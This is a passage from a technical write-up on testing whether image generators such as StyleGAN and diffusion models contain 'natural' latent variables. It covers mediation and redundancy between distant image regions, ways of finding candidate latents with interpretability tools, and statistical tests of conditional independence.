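Two patches more than 282 pixels apart can therefore share noise only from the three coarsest resolutions, which have 672 noise inputs in total. The style vector alone doesn't guarantee that these patches are independent, because coarse noise might affect the curl of the hair in both. Adding the 672 inputs to the latent would remove this shared source of variation. But some of those inputs affect only one of the patches, so the enlarged latent fails the redundancy condition.

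### Normalisation as a link between regions

The original StyleGAN has a further link between distant regions. After each layer it applies adaptive instance normalisation to every feature map, the grid of activations for one feature:

AdaIN(x) = y_s (x − μ) / σ + y_b

The style supplies the scale y_s and the offset y_b. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the whole feature map, so a noise input in one corner slightly changes the values everywhere. No two regions are therefore strictly independent given the style, however far apart they are.

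This link is weak in a simplified case. If a feature map contains only independent Gaussian noise, then after its mean is subtracted, the averages of two non-overlapping patches that each cover a fraction f of the map have a correlation of −f/(1 − f). If each patch covers a sixteenth of the map, the correlation is −0.067 and the patches share about 0.003 bits of information, whatever the map's resolution. Dividing by σ adds a further dependence, which is small as long as no single position dominates the map.

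In practice, a single position could dominate the others. Most StyleGAN images contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found it in all feature maps from the 64 by 64 resolution upwards, even when it was hard to see in the finished image. They hypothesise that the blob is a strong local spike that raises σ and so controls the strength of the signal everywhere else. The blob was missing from perhaps 0.1% of images, and those were badly corrupted. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also traces the blobs to activations that grow very large.

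The spike links regions in a mediation test only if the noise affects its size, because a spike determined by the style alone has a constant effect once the style is fixed. Neither paper establishes whether the noise affects the spike's size, so a researcher who uses the original StyleGAN would have to measure this.

StyleGAN2 removes the link. It replaces the measured standard deviation with the one expected from the weights:

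σⱼ = √( Σ (sᵢ wᵢⱼₖ)² )

The sum runs over the input features i and the positions k within the convolution, w stands for the convolution weights, and sᵢ is the scale that the style sets for feature i. None of these depends on the noise. When Karras and colleagues made this change, the droplets disappeared, which supports their hypothesis. For a fixed style, two regions of a StyleGAN2 image can depend on each other only through noise inputs that reach both. StyleGAN2 also drops one of the two coarsest noise grids, so 656 inputs, instead of 672, can link patches more than 282 pixels apart.

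### Does the style vector hold the abstractions?

Some people on alignment forums argue that StyleGAN is a ready-made example of natural abstraction, with the style as the abstraction and the noise as the detail that is irrelevant at a distance. The experiments with faces give this some support. The architecture determines how far across the image each input's effect can extend, but not what the network uses that input for, and the network learned without any labels to control identity through the style and the placement of hairs through the noise.

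The match is incomplete because coarse noise can affect distant regions and the style contains details that only one region shows. When Karras and colleagues copied parts of the style from one face to another, the coarse layers transferred pose, face shape and glasses, the middle layers transferred whether the eyes were open, and the fine layers transferred the colour scheme and fine texture. A patch of chin is unlikely to reveal whether the eyes are open, so the full style vector probably fails the redundancy condition for small patches, even where it mediates almost perfectly. A smaller quantity computed from it, such as skin colour or lighting, is a better candidate. Researchers have looked for such quantities in StyleSpace, the space of the generator's per-layer style settings.

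The training images narrow the argument further. In ordinary photographs, one of the most important facts that distant regions share is what kind of object is shown. For a generator trained only on faces, that fact is the same in every image.

Later designs show that a good generator doesn't need this split. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, removed the noise inputs while developing StyleGAN3. The Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from training images, improved from 4.79 to 4.54 (lower is better). They removed the inputs because they wanted to stop details from sticking to fixed pixel positions, and the noise was one of the position cues available to the network. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives the example of teeth that stay in place when the head turns.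 Without noise inputs, the style determines the entire image, so mediation is trivial again.

Other kinds of image may favour the split. *Towards Universal Texture Synthesis by Combining Texton Broadcasting with Noise Injection* (2022) reports that noise inputs helped greatly with textures. *InfinityGAN* (2021) gives its generator a vector for the overall appearance, separate local variables for structure, and noise for the finest texture. If the local variables in two distant places are independent, fixing the overall vector makes those places independent even before training.

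### How strongly each style latent affects the image

The styles at different layers don't contribute equally. In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models*, Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2025) measured how much each latent has to change before the image loses a given amount of information about the original. They tested a StyleGAN2 trained on cars, a small NVAE trained on 32 by 32 images, and BigBiGAN, a GAN trained on a wide range of objects.

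For each group of latents, Serez and colleagues trained a small network to alter only that group. A second network matched each altered image to its original. Its error, the InfoNCE loss, rises as the two images share less information. They stopped training when the loss reached a target of about 1 for the GANs, and reported a loss of 0.60 for the NVAE. They then measured the average size of the alteration. A group that needs a large alteration has little influence on the image.

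| Latents altered | Loss reached | Average size of the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, layers 1–4 | 0.99 | 15.1 |
| StyleGAN2, layers 5–8 | 1.14 | 29.0 |
| StyleGAN2, layers 9–12 | 0.94 | 38.0 |
| StyleGAN2, layers 13–16 | 0.11 | 134.4 |
| NVAE, group 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| NVAE, group 2 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| NVAE, group 3 | 0.60 | 1.18 |

Early latents had the most influence in every model. Even very large alterations to the last four layers of StyleGAN2 left the images easy to match. The pattern was stronger in BigBiGAN, where an alteration of 0.67 was enough at the first of six levels but 21.22 was needed at the fifth. At the sixth, an alteration of almost 595 raised the loss only to 0.14.

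These figures rank the latents but don't give the number of bits in each. The loss provides only a lower bound on mutual information:

I(X; X′) ≥ log(2K − 1) − loss

With K equal to the batch size of 64, the bound can't exceed about 7 bits, far less than two nearly identical images share. Pairs with equal losses were therefore about equally hard to match, but may still share different amounts of information. Serez and colleagues also point out that mutual information ignores any change that can be undone exactly, such as multiplying every pixel by a constant. An image test could therefore count a change of brightness or colour across the whole picture as no change.

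The ranking helps narrow the search for a latent, since the last layers of StyleGAN2 can probably be left out. It doesn't test mediation, because Serez and colleagues compared whole images with altered versions of themselves, not two regions of one image. They altered only the styles in StyleGAN2, so they didn't estimate how much the noise inputs contribute.

### Four candidates in a diffusion model

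To build a diffusion model, researchers add noise to images and train a network to predict the clean image from the noisy one. The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and expands it again. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A deterministic sampler runs these steps without adding randomness, while a stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step.

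The starting noise is the obvious candidate for a latent, but it has as many numbers as the image. A deterministic sampler computes every pixel from the starting noise, so the noise trivially mediates the dependence between distant regions. With a stochastic sampler, noise added in later steps replaces the starting noise, which then carries almost no information about the finished image. Conditioning on it therefore leaves distant regions about as dependent as before. The same trained network can pass or fail a mediation test depending on the sampler.

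A partly denoised state is more promising, provided the sampler is stochastic. Each step has the form

next state = prediction from the current state + independent noise at each pixel

Given the current state, the pixels of the next state are independent by design, as a simple VAE's pixels are given its latent. Given a state many steps earlier, they need not be independent, because the network can use noise that entered one region to change its prediction for another. Denoising may in practice rely mostly on nearby pixels, but a U-Net can link any two regions. A state just before the end mediates trivially because it is close to a copy of the image, so the earlier states, when much of the image is still undetermined, are the informative ones.

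Internal activations are functions of the current state, so fixing all of them at an early layer may also fix the state. Conditioning on them would then add nothing to conditioning on the state itself. A small summary of the activations, such as a few features from a sparse autoencoder, leaves much more of the state undetermined, and the architecture does not guarantee that it mediates.

The text prompt is the smallest candidate and easy for people to understand. A prompt such as "a red bicycle" doesn't specify the direction of the sun, so distant patches will usually still share information about the light. A longer prompt might remove more of this dependence, but the architecture doesn't guarantee the result either way. Redundancy is harder to achieve, because the prompt can't be inferred from some patches, such as a patch of tyre.

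### When a diffusion model settles on a scene

In *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models*, Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2024) studied how much partly denoised states reveal about the finished image. They trained a diffusion model on Shapes3D, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Six labels describe each picture: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's shape, size and orientation. The labels have 480,000 possible combinations, so specifying one takes about 18.9 bits if all are equally likely.

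They used three methods. The first trained simple linear classifiers to read the labels from the network's activations at 11 noise levels, with 162 sets of activations at each level. The second estimated the mutual information between a label φ and the state Y:

I(Yₜ; φ) = I(Y₀; φ) + ½ E ∫₀ᵗ mₛ² ‖ E[V|Yₛ] − E[V|Yₛ, φ] ‖² ds

Time runs from the starting noise at 0 towards the finished image V, and mₛ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The formula compares the best prediction of the image from the state alone with the best prediction from the state and the label. If the state doesn't yet show the floor's colour, a label giving that colour changes the prediction for many pixels. Once the state shows it, the label no longer changes the prediction and the integral stops growing.

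The third method, forking, comes closest to testing a latent. Franzese and colleagues stopped generation at a partly denoised state, made 100 copies and continued each with different noise. They repeated this for 10 starting points and used an image classifier to check whether the copies ended with the same labels. In one example with four copies, the state was still quite noisy, yet all four finished images had the same shape and the same three colours, and differed only in the object's size and orientation.

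Across the three methods, floor colour, wall colour and shape generally settled earlier than the other labels. Franzese and colleagues relate this order to how much of the picture each label affects. This fits the idea that a generator settles widely shared facts before local ones. However, the paper shows the results only as curves, without printed values, and the formula itself gives more weight to labels that change many pixels.

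The study doesn't measure whether anything mediates between regions, and Shapes3D would be a poor dataset for this. It contains one picture for each combination of its six labels, so the labels fix every pixel of the training images, and any two regions are therefore independent given the labels.

Forking could still be adapted to test mediation in richer images, because the copies are samples of the finished image given one fixed state. Suppose half the copies have a red floor and half a blue one. Two patches of floor then share 1 bit of information even though the state is the same for all copies, so the state does not mediate between them. If the patches vary independently across the copies, and the state is far from a finished image, that is some evidence of real mediation.

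### Which passes count

Mediation is evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the architecture, sampler and dataset allow it to fail. A researcher should therefore list the random inputs that remain once the latent is fixed and trace which of them reach both regions. If none do, the regions are independent given the latent by design, so passing the test isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

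It helps to repeat the test on an untrained copy of the generator, because if the latent mediates equally well there, training may have contributed nothing. The comparison has to include how much information the regions share before the latent is fixed, since an untrained network may produce regions that have little in common. A pass is meaningful when the regions share substantial information, some remaining random input could link them, and a latent much smaller than the image makes them nearly independent. The redundancy condition still has to be tested separately.

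## Finding candidate latent variables inside a generator

A meaningful test needs a latent much smaller than the image, and a large generator has thousands of internal variables from which a researcher could build one. Most methods for searching these variables were developed for image editing. They look for variables that correspond to visible things such as trees or smiles, not for natural latents, so their results may be evidence about mediation, redundancy or neither. A few other methods start from the theory and train a network to find what distant regions of the image share.

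Whatever the method, the candidate must take one value per image, either a number or a list of numbers. Otherwise, its entropy and its mutual information with a region are undefined.

### Reading the structure of a GAN

The earliest of these methods date from 2018 to 2020, when GANs were the leading image generators. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units that represent objects. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its activations form a coarse map of the image. They enlarged each map to image size, marked where the activation exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked region with the region that a separate network had labelled as, for example, "table". They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of many colours and shapes with an IoU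 of 0.34, and 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or parts of tables.

A match might be only a correlation, so they also switched units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. When they switched off the tree units in a generator of church images, the trees shrank and the buildings stayed. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) adds that the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. It also reports that switching on the 20 units most specific to doors easily added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees or sky.

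These experiments provide no evidence for or against either condition. Bau and colleagues used mutual information to choose each unit's threshold, but they measured it between a unit and a label at the same positions, not between two regions. The result with doors shows that the door units only partly explain where doors appear, because the surroundings matter too.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they computed the style vectors for many random inputs and found the principal components of those vectors. This gives 512 directions, ordered by variance, and every image has a coordinate along each one. A user edits an image by changing a coordinate and running the generator again.

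In the generators examined, only the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and shape. The first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 controlled subtle details. Many components changed several things at once. One turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender, although applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation.

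The coordinates are usable candidates because each takes one value per image. A researcher could fix the first 20, then the first 100, and measure how much information distant regions still share. But the order of the components is only a rough guide because it reflects variation in the style vector, and a direction with a large variance may affect only one corner of the image.

In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) also found that these edits could be highly entangled, meaning that one control changed several attributes. They obtained cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates, whereas mediation concerns independence between regions.

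*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) examines the separate style settings, called channels, that StyleGAN2 computes for each layer. It identifies channels that visibly change only one small area of the image, and finds that a few channels usually control each attribute. *StyleFusion* (2021) describes a related tool by Collins and colleagues. They divided an image into parts such as hair and skin by clustering the activations, then built a matrix of how strongly each channel corresponds to each part.

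Someone looking for a redundant latent would start with the channels in this matrix that correspond to several parts, whereas an editor would look for channels that correspond to only one. But the matrix alone can't determine whether a channel is a redundant latent, because all the channels come from the same style vector and may be correlated. For example, a channel that affects only the hair could make it grey, and wrinkled skin would then be evidence about that channel's value.

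### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a generator is the matrix of output changes per input change, so a small change δ to the input changes the image by approximately Jδ. A singular value decomposition splits J into pairs, each consisting of a direction in the input and the pattern of pixel changes, u, that a step in that direction produces. Each pair's singular value, σ, gives the size of the effect.

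Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, mention two uses of this method on diffusion models. Park and colleagues took the Jacobian from the U-Net's input to its narrowest layer, and Chen and colleagues took it from the input to the model's prediction of the clean image. Both used the results as editing directions.

The Jacobian of the image has a more direct link to mediation than the other methods so far. Suppose the inputs vary slightly and independently around one image, each with variance s². The covariance between the pixels of two regions is then approximately

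Cov(X₁, X₂) ≈ s² Σ σₖ² uₖ₁ uₖ₂ᵀ

Here uₖ₁ and uₖ₂ are the parts of the k-th pattern that fall in the first and second regions. A pattern that lies wholly in one region contributes nothing to the sum, however large its singular value. Ranking directions by singular value, as someone editing images would, therefore mixes causes shared by both regions with strong local ones. A researcher studying dependence between distant regions should instead decompose the covariance between them.

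This calculation holds only near one image. A direction that brightens a street scene may do something else to a portrait, so a local direction doesn't yet define a variable with a value for every image. The approximation also doesn't capture dependence that doesn't appear as covariance.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by rewriting a list of activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

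h ≈ Σ sₖ fₖ, with most sₖ equal to 0

The patterns fₖ are called features, and sₖ is the strength of each. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum is close to h while only a few features are active at once. It requires no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can produce an image in one to four steps. Of the model's 11 blocks that receive the text prompt, they chose the four that affected the image most and recorded each one's output for 1.5 million prompts. Each block divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid, which gave 384 million lists of activations per block. The main autoencoder for each block has 5,120 features, of which at most 160 are active at any grid position.

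To test whether the features cause what they appear to represent, Surkov and colleagues built an image-editing benchmark called RIEBench. It starts with two images generated from the same initial noise and nearly the same prompt, for example one of a bunny and one of a pig. A segmentation model outlines the two animals. The benchmark then finds the features that differ most between them and transfers those features from the pig to the bunny. It measures how well the result matches the pig prompt and how much it differs from the original bunny image.

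For the same amount of change, features gave a better match than individual neurons or a direct transfer of activations in eight of nine types of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere. The network may have had the same information from another source, such as the prompt. Direct transfer also worked well, so part of the advantage of features is that they can be combined finely.

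Surkov and colleagues also measured how far an edit spreads. They subtracted ten times a feature's activation, then compared how much pixels changed where the feature had been strongly active with how much they changed where it had been inactive. The largest possible change is 765.

| Block | Apparent role | Change where the feature was active | Change where it was inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 148.2 | 116.0 |
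| mid.0 | Unclear | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | Colour and texture | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The caption to these figures gives the two columns in the opposite order, but the text describes stronger effects inside the active area for the last two blocks, which fits the edits shown. On this reading, composition features change inactive areas by 78% as much as active ones, compared with 21% for colour and texture features, so composition features are better places to look for information shared between distant parts of the image. But even if a feature changes distant pixels, it may not be possible to infer the feature from them, and such a strong intervention may put the network in a state it would never normally reach.

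A candidate latent variable also needs one value per image, but each block has 5,120 feature strengths at each of 256 positions, or about 1.3 million per image. Fixing all of them would nearly copy the image, while fixing those at one position would ignore the other positions. A simple compromise is to average each feature over all positions, as Surkov and colleagues did to find the images where a feature was most active. The average is a usable candidate, although it discards where in the image the feature was active.

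### Grouping small features into objects

Another option is to combine many small features into a few larger units. Goodfire trained its own sparse autoencoder on SDXL Turbo's composition block, with 10,240 features and an average of ten active per position. No single feature represented a cat's head. Painting with the strongest feature in a "cat head" group produced a strange creature, while painting with the whole group produced a cat.

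Goodfire formed the groups with non-negative matrix factorization. This method takes a table of feature strengths, with a row for each of the 256 positions and a column for each feature, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One gives each group's strength at each position, and the other gives the mixture of features in each group. Goodfire found that three to eight groups gave the most intuitive division of an image. In one image, three groups corresponded to background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field.

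The groups capture repetition across positions, which is related to redundancy. If the same grass features occur in 100 positions, one group can describe them all. However, Goodfire fitted the groups separately for each image, so the second group might be a horse in one picture and a table in the next. A researcher can't calculate the entropy of a variable whose meaning changes between images. Fitting one set of groups to many images would solve this, but it might require far more than eight groups.

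Some features encode position instead of content. Goodfire found one that was active only in the corners of images and another that was active only along the top border. A feature like this has the same value in every image, so it is no more useful as a latent than a constant. Goodfire excluded these features when it fitted the groups.

It also found features for interactions. Painting the feature for "squaring up to fight" between two animals made them turn to face each other. This feature is an interesting candidate because it coordinates two separate parts of the picture and might be inferable from each animal's posture. But the demonstration shows only that the feature can cause the coordination. The animals could still have many other things in common once the feature is fixed.

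### Composition before the first step is complete

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied how such features develop as Stable Diffusion v1.4 turns noise into an image over 50 steps. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the process. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's label when the intersection over union (IoU) of their areas was above 0.5.

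They then generated images from 5,000 new prompts and tried to predict the outline of each object from the active features. At the first step, before the model had completed an update, the predicted outlines already matched those in the finished image with an IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own prediction of the image was a featureless blur. The layout was largely settled by the middle of the process.

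An IoU of 0.26 means that two areas of equal size overlap by about 41%. The figure is hard to interpret alone, because a prediction covering the whole picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it. The sampler was also deterministic, so the prompt and starting noise fixed the layout from the outset. Tinaz and colleagues show that a simple method can already extract some of this information.

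They also intervened on the features. At an early stage, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image, but attempts to impose a cartoon style changed the composition instead. In the middle stage, they could change the style but not the layout. Near the end, both kinds of intervention altered only fine texture.

The layout features are a promising candidate because they are far smaller than the starting noise and describe the whole scene. The study doesn't test redundancy, since it predicts each part of the outline from features at the same position. A test of redundancy would hide those positions and predict the object's location from distant ones. Testing mediation would require many images with the same early features but different remaining noise.

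### Features matched to human concepts

Features learned without supervision may not match the concepts people use. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first trains a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model's activations, then uses 1,000 labeled real images per concept to learn which of the autoencoder's features matter for that concept. It then shifts the activations along the learned direction to test the effect. The editing precision ratio measures this effect by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes.

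Editing with one feature gave the highest average score for all five facial attributes in the main comparison. For smiling it scored 4.47, against 3.36 for the next best method. For a big nose it scored 1.06, against 1.04, a tiny difference given a standard deviation of about 0.6 over 32 images.

He and colleagues also tested how well the chosen features could identify each attribute. They used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

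| Attribute | Accuracy with 1 feature | Accuracy with 4 features | Accuracy with 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

The text gives accuracies above 93% for all the classifiers with 16 features, but two are well below that. More importantly, He and colleagues found that using more features made edits less precise, even though it makes a smile easier to detect. If the classifier's errors are balanced, the single feature that edits a smile most precisely leaves about 0.91 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the person is smiling, while 16 features leave about 0.06 bits.

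The classifier behind these accuracies uses features of the whole image, but a redundancy test would require it to work on one region at a time. He and colleagues point out that smiling changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, which makes the right feature hard to identify. Smiling might do well in a redundancy test, because several parts of the face carry the same information.

Work on these features still focuses on control. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from diffusion models. Erasing a concept doesn't show what remains shared between the regions of other images.

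### Why a good control need not be a natural latent

A feature that people can recognise and use to edit images is not necessarily a natural latent. Härkönen and colleagues took a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, fixed the first eight principal components and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same, while the cat's appearance and the background varied. When they instead randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose varied and the appearance stayed roughly the same. The first eight components therefore control pose effectively, but this doesn't establish that they are a natural latent.

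They did not measure dependence between regions, but two patches of fur, one on the cat's shoulder and one on its hip, would still be dependent after the pose is fixed. Suppose the cat faces left or right and has dark or light fur, with all four combinations equally likely, and each patch is large enough to show both direction and colour. The patches then share 2 bits of information. Fixing the pose removes 1 bit, and the other remains because both patches still show the fur colour.

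Pose satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, even though it is easy to recognise and works perfectly as a control here. The same was true of colour alone in the first section's toy picture. Better editing would not make pose pass mediation, because the missing bit of information is about a different variable.

A local control fails for a different reason. If a feature changes only the cat's left ear, and nothing else in the image is correlated with it, the right ear gives no information about it. The feature then fails redundancy, even if people can recognize it easily. The entanglement that editors try to remove can therefore be worth keeping, because it can make distant regions share information. For example, Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also moved it onto an open road, perhaps because advertisements often show sports cars there.

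Researchers can also sometimes read a variable from a generator without being able to edit it. Tinaz and colleagues could read the layout very accurately in the final stage of generation, when their interventions could no longer change it. They suspect that connections bypassing the edited layer weaken such interventions. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a variable is unsuitable as a latent.

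A mediation test has to select images in which the latent has a given value rather than force the latent to take that value, because only the selected images give the conditional mutual information in the definition of mediation. Suppose two patches get their colours from separate coin tosses, and a feature is active whenever the colours match. Selecting images where the feature is active makes the patches dependent, as announcing a match did for the two coins in the first section. If a researcher instead forces the feature on and later layers ignore it, the patches remain independent.

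### Predicting a region from distant pixels

An alternative to searching for recognisable features is to train a network on the dependence itself. One proposal uses two networks, F and G. From each image x, a researcher cuts out a small patch C and hides a margin around it, leaving the distant pixels M. Network F turns M into a short list of numbers, and G turns this list into a probability distribution over the possible contents of C. Training maximises

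E[ log p( C | F(M) ) ]

Edges and textures usually continue into neighbouring pixels, so without a margin F could succeed by recording the pixels next to the patch. If the margin on the bicycle frame is wide, F would have to record facts about things like the paint and the light.

This objective bears directly on mediation. Since F(M) is computed from M, the information it misses is

I(C; M | F(M)) = I(C; M) − I(C; F(M))

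Better prediction increases the last term, provided G is flexible enough to represent the correct distribution. At the optimum the left side is zero, so the patch is independent of all the distant pixels given F(M). But F could achieve this by copying M, so its output needs a strict size limit.

Checking for redundancy requires a further step, because the distant pixels determine F(M) by construction but the patch may not. The proposal is therefore to run G in reverse to find the list of numbers that best explains a given patch. If many lists explain it equally well, the patch doesn't determine the latent. Under the proposal, G should also be more reliable than F, because when the same information appears in many places, F may read only one copy, whereas G has to reproduce it wherever it affects the patch.

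To find one latent for the whole image, a researcher would have to hide many patches in turn and require the same short summary to predict each one. A single patch is not enough because the summary that predicts a wheel may differ from the one that predicts the sky.

Masked autoencoders already train on a similar task. They hide a random subset of an image's patches, often three-quarters of them, and predict the missing pixels from the visible patches. Hidden patches usually lie right beside visible ones, so local detail helps predict them. The standard loss trains the network to predict each pixel's average value rather than its distribution. The network also keeps a separate vector for each visible patch.

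Kong and colleagues, in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023), analyse what a masked autoencoder can learn. They assume that a hierarchy of latents produces each image, with broad facts about the scene near the top and fine details near the bottom. Under their assumptions, the network recovers latents shared by the visible and hidden parts of the image. How much of the image is hidden and the size of the patches determine the level of those latents. If too little or too much is hidden, the network recovers low-level latents.

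This supports the idea that predicting hidden pixels can uncover shared causes that mediate between the visible and hidden parts. It doesn't establish redundancy across separate regions, because the network uses all the visible patches together. The analysis also assumes the hierarchy, whereas a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis has to find out whether a small set of shared latents exists.

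### Maximising the information in every region

A second objective covers both conditions at once. It looks for the latent with the largest sum of mutual information with the regions:

S = Σ I(Xᵢ; Λ)

For n regions and a latent computed from the image without extra noise, the definitions of the two errors give

mediation error = T − S + H(Λ)

total redundancy error = n H(Λ) − S

Here T is the total correlation, ΣH(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ), which for two regions is their mutual information. If the latent's entropy is fixed, each extra bit of S reduces both errors by one bit. Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the lowest mediation error therefore also has the lowest redundancy error.

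For example, the two patches in the toy bicycle picture from the first section share 1 bit of colour and 1 bit of light, and each has 1 bit of grain of its own. All values in the table are in bits.

| Candidate latent | Entropy | S | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left grain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour and left grain | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and light | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
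| Colour, light and left grain | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

At each size, the candidate with the larger S has the smaller errors. But S is largest for the last candidate, which is worse than colour and light alone, so the objective works only with a limit on entropy. A researcher would raise the limit gradually. Up to 2 bits, the mediation error falls without making redundancy worse. Beyond that, the extra entropy adds only grain.

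Real images have no such clean boundary. With noisy pixels, even the first bit adds some redundancy error, and many further bits may keep reducing the mediation error.

The objective also favours facts that many regions reveal. With ten regions, adding an independent bit that all ten reveal reduces the mediation error by 9 bits and adds no redundancy error, whereas adding one that only two reveal reduces the mediation error by 1 bit and adds 8 bits of redundancy error. A fact about a small object would therefore enter the latent late or not at all.

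Predicting distant pixels has an advantage here, because the grain of one patch doesn't help to predict another. The sum S counts the grain, because it can be inferred from the patch that contains it. But S has the advantages of treating all regions alike and taking the redundancy condition into account during training. Both objectives need a latent rounded to a limited number of values and depend on estimates of information that are difficult to make for images.

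The sum can also rank existing features. A researcher could average each of SDXL Turbo's 5,120 composition features over the image, round the result to a few levels, and estimate its mutual information with each region. Dividing S by n H(Λ) gives a score of 1 when each region alone is enough to determine the feature's value, and 1/n when only one region is enough and the others carry no information about it. Features with high scores would be good components for a latent, but only a test of the whole set could show whether they account for everything the regions share.

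## Measuring independence between regions, and what each region reveals

A ranking of features only narrows down which ones are worth testing. For each candidate, a researcher must then measure how much information two regions still share once the latent is known, and how well each region alone reveals the latent. The first is harder to measure because some methods miss real dependence and others detect dependence that isn't there.

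### Fixing the latent and redrawing everything else

The simplest procedure applies when the latent is one of the generator's inputs, such as StyleGAN2's style vector. The researcher draws a value for the latent, holds it fixed, and generates many images with fresh values for all the other random inputs. The researcher then cuts the same left and right regions out of every image. If the latent mediates between the regions, pairs from the same image should be statistically indistinguishable from pairs that combine the left region of one of these images with the right region of another.

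To test whether the paired regions are independent given the latent, the researcher calculates a measure of dependence for the real pairs, then shuffles the right-hand regions among the images and recalculates it, perhaps 999 times. If the regions are independent, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the highest. This is true for any measure and any number of images. Many measures come out above zero in a finite sample even when the regions are independent, and the shuffled values show the size of this offset.

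Conditional mutual information is an average over the latent's values, so the researcher has to repeat the procedure at many values, for example with 200 images at each of 50 values. The researcher must shuffle regions only among images with the same value. Swapping regions between a red bicycle and a blue one would also destroy the dependence that the latent explains, and the comparison would then test whether the regions are independent without conditioning on the latent.

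The procedure turns one conditional test into a set of ordinary independence tests. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, describe this reduction for a conditioning variable with two values. With a generator, the reduction also works for continuous latents, because a researcher can reuse the same latent value as often as necessary.

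If a diffusion model's sampler is stochastic, a partly denoised state can play the same role as an input, because a researcher can continue from it many times with fresh noise, as in the forking experiments.

An internal activation is harder to hold fixed, because the earlier layers compute it from the inputs. The researcher would have to find many combinations of inputs that produce the same value. Forcing the activation to that value answers a different question, as the previous section explained. Selecting images whose activation is close to a target works for one or two numbers. But a latent of 20 numbers, each sorted into four levels, has about a trillion possible combinations, so hardly any two images would share one.

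The GANSpace components fall between these cases. A researcher can fix some of them and redraw the rest, as Härkönen and colleagues did. Principal components are uncorrelated but may still depend on each other, so redrawing them independently can give style vectors that the mapping network would almost never produce. The dependence between regions in those images may differ from the dependence in ordinary samples.

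### Correlation and a noisy readout

Correlation is the easiest measure to calculate. Suppose the average brightness of each region is the brightness S of the whole scene plus some noise of its own:

X₁ = S + N₁ and X₂ = S + N₂

All three sources are independent and normally distributed, S with variance 1 and each N with variance 0.25. The two brightnesses then have a correlation ρ of 1/1.25 = 0.8. For jointly normal variables, the correlation determines the mutual information:

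I(X₁; X₂) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

This gives 0.737 bits. Partial correlation measures the correlation that remains after a linear prediction from the latent Λ has been subtracted from both variables:

ρ₁₂·Λ = (ρ₁₂ − ρ₁Λ ρ₂Λ) / √[(1 − ρ₁Λ²)(1 − ρ₂Λ²)]

If Λ is the true brightness S, its correlation with each region is 0.894. The product of these two correlations is 0.8, so the numerator is zero and no information remains.

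In practice a researcher may have only a noisy readout of S. Suppose the readout is S plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Its correlation with each region is 0.8, so the partial correlation between the regions given the readout is (0.8 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.444, and they still share 0.159 bits. The table shows how this depends on the noise in the readout.

| Noise variance of the readout | Correlation that remains | Bits the regions still share |
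|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.160 | 0.019 |
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.424 |
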